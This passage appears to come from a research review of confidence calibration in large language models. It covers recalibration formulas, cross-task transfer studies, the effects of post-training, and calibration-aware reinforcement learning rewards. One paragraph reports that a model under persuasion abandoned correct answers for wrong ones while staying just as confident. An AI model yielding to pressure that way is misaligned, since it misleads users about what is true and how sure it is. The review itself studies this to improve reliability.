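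A model's calibration error can be similar on similar tasks. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.534 when it rated the emotional intensity of text and 0.507 when it rated humor. The errors of a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, differed more, at 0.464 and 0.316. Two rating tasks are too few to establish that DeepSeek-V3.2 has a stable gap between confidence and accuracy, and even a stable gap this large would be useful only for correcting the model's stated confidence.

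Calibration can also differ between tasks that both involve probability. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tests how well models express risks in words, using its own scale on which higher is better. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 at explaining how likely an event was, but no model scored above 0.40 at explaining how uncertain an estimate was. Expressing risks in words is a different skill from judging one's own answers, so these scores are only indirect evidence about the calibration gap.

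Developers could provide much better data on gap consistency, but most do not seem to publish any. The nine reports in which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results do include results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks. They cover the three commercial models named at the beginning, as well as DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. The review covers one release per family, and several of these developers have since released newer models, so it doesn't show what their latest reports contain. Developers already grade the answers on these benchmarks. To make gaps comparable across tasks, they would also have to record a confidence for each answer and publish each task's average confidence, accuracy and number of questions.

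## Experiments that recalibrate or retrain models and test them on other tasks

Benchmark comparisons measure a model's calibration gap on each task, but they don't show how correcting the model's confidence would change those gaps. Researchers can test this by using graded answers from one task to make the correction and then measuring calibration on another. Some experiments apply a formula to a finished model's confidences, and others retrain the model.

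### Temperature and Platt scaling

The two most common formulas work with odds, c/(1 − c). A confidence of 0.9 has odds of 9, or nine to one.

- Temperature scaling: new odds = (old odds)^(1/T), with T above 0
- Platt scaling: new odds = e^b · (old odds)^a

This T changes only the reported confidence, not how randomly the model picks its tokens. The table applies each formula to five confidences.

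| Original confidence | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Platt scaling, a = 0.5, b = −ln 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

When the temperature T is above 1, temperature scaling moves every confidence toward 0.5 but never past it, so it cannot correct a model that is right 30 percent of the time when its confidence is 0.9. Platt scaling can, because its offset b multiplies all the odds by the same factor. Researchers usually choose T, or a and b, to minimize log loss on a set of graded answers. As long as a is positive, neither formula changes how the answers rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same.

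Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 but gets 75 percent right on the task used for fitting. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers the confidence to 0.75, which matches the accuracy. On a new task with an accuracy of 0.6, the same correction halves the model's overconfidence from 0.30 to 0.15. If accuracy on the new task is instead 0.9, the model was already calibrated, and the correction makes it underconfident by 0.15. The correction worsens the Brier score whenever accuracy on the new task is above 0.825, the midpoint between 0.75 and 0.9.

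Recalibration works much better on new questions from the same task than on other tasks. Hao and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on half of a set of MMLU questions. ECE fell from 0.190 to 0.091 on that half and from 0.183 to 0.090 on the other half.

### A transfer study with 13 judges

Afrin and Shihab tested whether such corrections carry over between tasks. Their models acted as judges, each reading another model's answer and giving a probability that it was correct. The 13 judges were eight open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, four with 7 to 9 billion, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The eight domains included mathematics, program code, reading comprehension and summarization, with 40 questions each.

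In every domain, Afrin and Shihab set aside 24 questions for fitting or testing and kept the other 16 as a small graded sample. Each transfer takes a correction fitted for one judge in an old domain and tests it in a new one. The main experiment covers eight judges and 56 ordered pairs of domains, which gives 448 transfers. The five other judges add 280, and repeating the main experiment with answers from a second model adds 448, for a total of 1,176.

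The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the corrected confidence has a worse Brier score than the original on the new domain's 24 test questions. The table gives the results for the 448 main transfers.

| Correction | Graded answers used for fitting | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | One other domain | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Temperature | One other domain | −0.147 | 0.13 |
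| Temperature | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 0.17 |
| Platt | 16 from the new domain | −0.136 | 0.12 |
| Temperature | 16 from the new domain | −0.171 | 0.09 |

In Afrin and Shihab's results, fitting on new labels instead of labels from the old domain cut the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12 for Platt scaling, but only from 0.13 to 0.09 for temperature scaling. Their summary compares the 0.34 for Platt scaling fitted on the old domain (95 percent interval 0.18 to 0.48) with the 0.09 for temperature scaling with 16 new labels (0.00 to 0.24), a comparison that changes both the formula and the source of the labels.

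Platt scaling probably transfers poorly because, unlike temperature scaling, it can set the confidence of almost every answer to roughly the accuracy on the old domain. In about a fifth of the fits, a was below 0.01, so the judge's original confidence had almost no effect on the result.

A constant confidence of 0.5 would have improved the Brier score almost as much as the best method in the table, without any labels. It always scores 0.25, which is 0.164 better than the original average of 0.414. Stronger judges could do better than this constant after recalibration. The four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started at 0.299, and Platt scaling with 16 new labels brought them to about 0.18. Platt scaling fitted on another domain made them slightly worse on average (+0.018) and had a harm rate of 0.55. Claude Sonnet 4.5 similarly improved by 0.052 with new labels and worsened by 0.052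 without them.

### Can the difference in accuracy predict failure?

The difference in accuracy between the old task and the new one only weakly predicted how well a correction transferred. In Afrin and Shihab's main transfers, its correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With answers from the second model, the correlation was 0.09. It would have been 0.44 if they had used the same labels to measure both the accuracy difference and the outcome, but part of that correlation would have come from shared sampling error.

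The weak correlation makes sense, because a difference in accuracy does no damage when average confidence changes with it. Suppose a correction makes average confidence equal to accuracy on the old task. By the inequality between the gap and calibration error (their Lemma 2), the calibration error on the new task is then at least

|change in accuracy| − |change in average corrected confidence|.

If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.50 while average confidence falls only to 0.75, the calibration error is at least the difference, 0.25. If average confidence also falls to 0.50, this lower bound is zero. Calibration can still be poor, as their Proposition 4 shows with reversed scores.

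The judge's original Brier score on the 16 graded answers from the new domain was a better predictor. It was related to the corrected score for both sets of answers, even after Afrin and Shihab controlled for other factors. Their formal test for rejecting a correction was valid but of little practical use, since in simulations with 1,024 labels per domain it detected only 13 percent of the corrections whose error exceeded the limit of 0.10. They recommend using the labels to fit a new correction instead.

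### Why ungraded answers are not enough

Afrin and Shihab's Proposition 5, whose proof appeared earlier, states that without further assumptions no procedure can guarantee calibration on a new task unless it has graded answers from that task. The proof uses two tasks that look identical, but accuracy is 0.25 on one and 0.75 on the other.

Sixteen graded answers are enough to tell the two tasks apart. The model would average 4 correct on one task and 12 on the other, and it would get 8 or more correct on the first task less than 3 percent of the time.

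The other way around Proposition 5 is to assume that the probability that an answer is correct depends on the input in the same way on both tasks. One can then give more weight to old questions that resemble the new ones. Afrin and Shihab prove that the exact weights recover the expected loss on the new task. In an artificial test where weighting should help, their implementation lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. It made no difference on the real domains, because questions from different domains had too little in common. A simple classifier typically identified a question's domain from its wording with an AUROC of 1.0.

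Another method used ungraded scores to estimate how accuracy had changed. It worsened the Brier score by 0.023 on average, with a harm rate of 0.49.

The study has several limits. With 24 test questions, a correction that makes no real difference can easily count as harmful by chance. For summaries and for questions about common misconceptions, the labels came mainly from word overlap with a reference answer, not from a direct check of correctness, though excluding those two domains changed the correlation only to 0.29. The answers came from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the judges were also small. Judging another model's answer also differs from judging one's own.

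### How post-training changes calibration

Developers train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and hold conversations. In OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, the base model's calibration curve was close to the diagonal, and the post-trained model's was clearly farther away.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* repeats the comparison with six newer open models on MMLU. It also separates the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant messages. The averages over the six models are as follows.

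| Version | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1 | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, without chat format | 71.8 | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, with chat format | 72.9 | 0.220 |

Post-training caused most of the increase in ECE, but its effect varied greatly between models. From the base model to the full chat version, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the larger Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smaller Gemma model. The study calculates ECE over the probabilities of all four options, not only the chosen one. If those probabilities add up to 1, they average 0.25, which is also the share of options that are correct. The calibration gap over all the options is then zero both before and after post-training, so comparing only the averages would not show the change.

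Base models can be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, reports that they are also remarkably well calibrated on open-ended questions when confidence is estimated by repeated sampling.

### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

The same study of six open models tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. The researchers placed the same answer either in the assistant's earlier message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message, then asked for the model's confidence in it. On MMLU, they did this for all four options, regardless of which one the model would have chosen. The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were when the answer appeared as the model's own.

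| Method | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.158 | +0.098 | +0.076 |
| Stated percentage | +0.181 | +0.179 | +0.112 |
| Verbal scale | +0.268 | +0.261 | +0.222 |

Only one option per question is correct, so the confidences in the four options should add up to 100 percent. They added up to between 198 and 315 percent, depending on the method, when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and to between 135 and 243 percent when the options came from the user. Moving the answer to the user's message therefore reduces overconfidence but does not remove it.

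The wording of the percentage prompt also changed slightly between the two conditions, from "the answer" to "your answer". This makes it harder to tell which part of the prompt caused the difference, but it doesn't undermine the advice to present answers as coming from the user.

The size of the effect depends on the task. For the larger Qwen3 model, the difference in stated percentage was 0.354 on multiple-choice MMLU, 0.256 on the same questions without options, 0.108 on TruthfulQA and 0.007 on GSM8K. Subtracting a constant from the model's confidence in its own answers would therefore correct too much on some tasks and too little on others.

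Two other papers suggest that confidence reflects more than whether an answer is correct. *Asking Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that confidence also depends on how plausible an answer is and where it came from. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer, report their confidence and then either commit to the answer or abstain. Confidence was more closely related to that decision than to correctness.

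A model's calibration can also change during a conversation about the same question. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B a question and then tried to persuade it to change its answer. The ECE of its token probabilities was higher on the second answer than on the first, by about 20 points on TriviaQA, 14 on SciQ and 10 on a third set of factual questions. The model often replaced correct answers with wrong ones without becoming less confident.

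### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Many developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model writes several answers to a question, a grader assigns each a reward, and training makes the answers with high rewards more likely. Usually the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model's confidence doesn't affect the reward.

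Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the reward:

reward = z − (c − z)²

If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)².

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. With log loss in place of the Brier penalty, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would get 0, more than the expected 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right. With the Brier penalty, the wrong answer still gets 0, but the other answer's expected reward is 0.25.

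Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with several paragraphs of text, but the paragraphs needed to answer it were sometimes missing. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six question sets not used in training, which covered facts, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | HotpotQA: ECE | Unseen sets: accuracy (%) | Unseen sets: ECE | Unseen sets: AUROC |
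|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness seems to have given nearly every answer a confidence of 1. Its ECE and Brier score both equaled its error rate on HotpotQA and on the unseen datasets, as they would if its confidence were always 1. Its ECE on HotpotQA therefore fell only because it got more answers right.

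With the Brier penalty, the model was almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA and much better calibrated than the base model on the unseen datasets, though its ECE of 0.21 there is still large. The rise in AUROC suggests that the model did more than lower its confidence uniformly.

Training that improves reasoning does not always harm calibration. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested six reasoning models on six datasets and found that these models expressed their confidence more accurately than non-reasoning models. Released reasoning models have usually had several kinds of training, so this result doesn't contradict what Damani and colleagues found for a single reward.

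### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) has the model state its confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. The reward trains the first estimate to match the share of correct answers among several attempts at the question, so it approximates μ(x) and targets capability calibration. The second estimate is trained to match z, which targets response calibration.

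They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They then tested the models on new problems of the same kind and three other question sets. The table gives the ECE of the final confidence. The Brier penalty row gives results for their own version of Damani and colleagues' method.

| Model and reward | Mathematics (trained) | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
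| 7B, before calibration training | 0.208 | 0.419 | 0.276 | 0.720 |
| 7B, correctness only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7B, Brier penalty | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B, before calibration training | 0.137 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.887 |
| 30B, correctness only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| 30B, Brier penalty | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
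| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

CALIBER reduced ECE on all four sets for both models. The results on mathematics may be slightly optimistic, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test problems to choose which stage of training to report. They did not use the other three sets to make this choice.

They also trained versions with the two targets swapped. The swapped 7B model was slightly better calibrated on mathematics (ECE of 0.024 versus 0.028) but clearly worse on SimpleQA (0.529 versus 0.296). A developer who tested only on mathematics would have picked the version that transfers less well.

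Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, offer an explanation for the errors that remain. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model states during training. In three models they examined, fewer than 5 percent of responses stated a confidence below 0.5 before this training. They prove that the training signal for any confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model states it, so a value the model almost never states becomes more common only slowly.

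Their remedy is to first train the model to imitate examples whose confidences are spread over the whole scale. Each example's target confidence is halfway between the share of correct answers to that question and the correctness of that response. They tried this stage before five kinds of reinforcement learning, all on mathematics. Averaged over the five, ECE fell from 18.3 to 13.2 percent on eight sets of mathematics problems and from 31.9 to 18.1 percent on eight sets of other questions.

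### Two families of tasks

These results suggest that confidence training on one kind of task helps on others. *Confidence is Not Universal* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), however, divides tasks into those that mainly require reasoning and those that mainly require finding or copying information. It reports that confidence training transferred within each group, but that training on one group made both calibration and accuracy worse on the other.

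The two sets of findings seem to conflict. HotpotQA involves finding information in supplied paragraphs, yet training on it helped Damani and colleagues' model on a group of datasets that included mathematics. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained on mathematics and saw lower average ECE on a group that included HotpotQA and other reading tasks.

Poor initial calibration may explain part of the improvement on other tasks. If a model is overconfident everywhere, training that lowers its confidence will reduce ECE on almost any task, even if the model has learned nothing about what makes the new task difficult. Averages over six or eight question sets can also hide a task on which calibration got worse.

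The training method may also affect calibration on other tasks. Damani and colleagues trained one mathematics model first to imitate written examples and then with reinforcement learning. On other tasks, it was the best calibrated of their mathematics-trained models, but its accuracy fell sharply. When Wang, Luo and colleagues used only the imitation stage of their own method, ECE on the non-mathematical sets fell from 46.9 to 25.5 percent, but AUROC also fell, from 65.7 to 61.2 percent. Imitation can therefore bring average confidence closer to accuracy while making confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

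*Confidence is Not Universal* proposes splitting confidence into uncertainty about the reasoning and uncertainty about where the evidence is. With this split, imitation alone restored transfer between the two families. If that result holds up, the earlier failure came from using one number for both kinds of uncertainty, not from a general inability to transfer.

### Fixed bias or dependence on the task

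A benchmark comparison that reports signed gaps between confidence and accuracy can show whether subtracting one constant from a model's confidence would help on every task. Transfer experiments can also test corrections that vary with the confidence level, and retraining experiments can test whether training makes a model's confidence more responsive to the task.

In Afrin and Shihab's main experiment, some of the error was common to most domains. Temperature scaling fitted on a single other domain achieved 86 percent of the improvement possible with 16 answers from the new domain (0.147 of 0.171), while Platt scaling achieved only 38 percent (0.052 of 0.136). The judges' confidences were too extreme in almost every domain, which temperature scaling can correct without data from the new domain. Platt scaling also carried over the other domain's overall level of confidence, which was wrong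 for the new domain because the right level differed between domains.

A retrained model can make the same mistake. In one of Finlay and colleagues' comparisons, the 30B model stated its confidence only before reasoning. Its ECE on mathematics was 0.023, nearly as good as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.508, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, its accuracy and ECE add up to 0.804, 0.804 and 0.805, so it apparently gave a confidence of about 0.8 to everything. That was close to its accuracy on the mathematics problems, but on SimpleQA it got only 5 percent right, and its ECE was 0.756.

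CALIBER made average confidence change with accuracy across tasks, but not by enough. The 7B model's accuracy was 0.73 higher on mathematics than on SimpleQA. Its accuracy and ECE on the two sets imply that its average confidence was at least 0.41 higher, a slope β of at least 0.55. The same model trained only for correctness had a slope of about 0.2. After Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower. With their preliminary stage, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.96 across the eight mathematics sets and from 0.51 to 0.73 across the eight others. The gap between confidence and accuracy can still vary between tasks, because a high correlation does not require a slope of 1.
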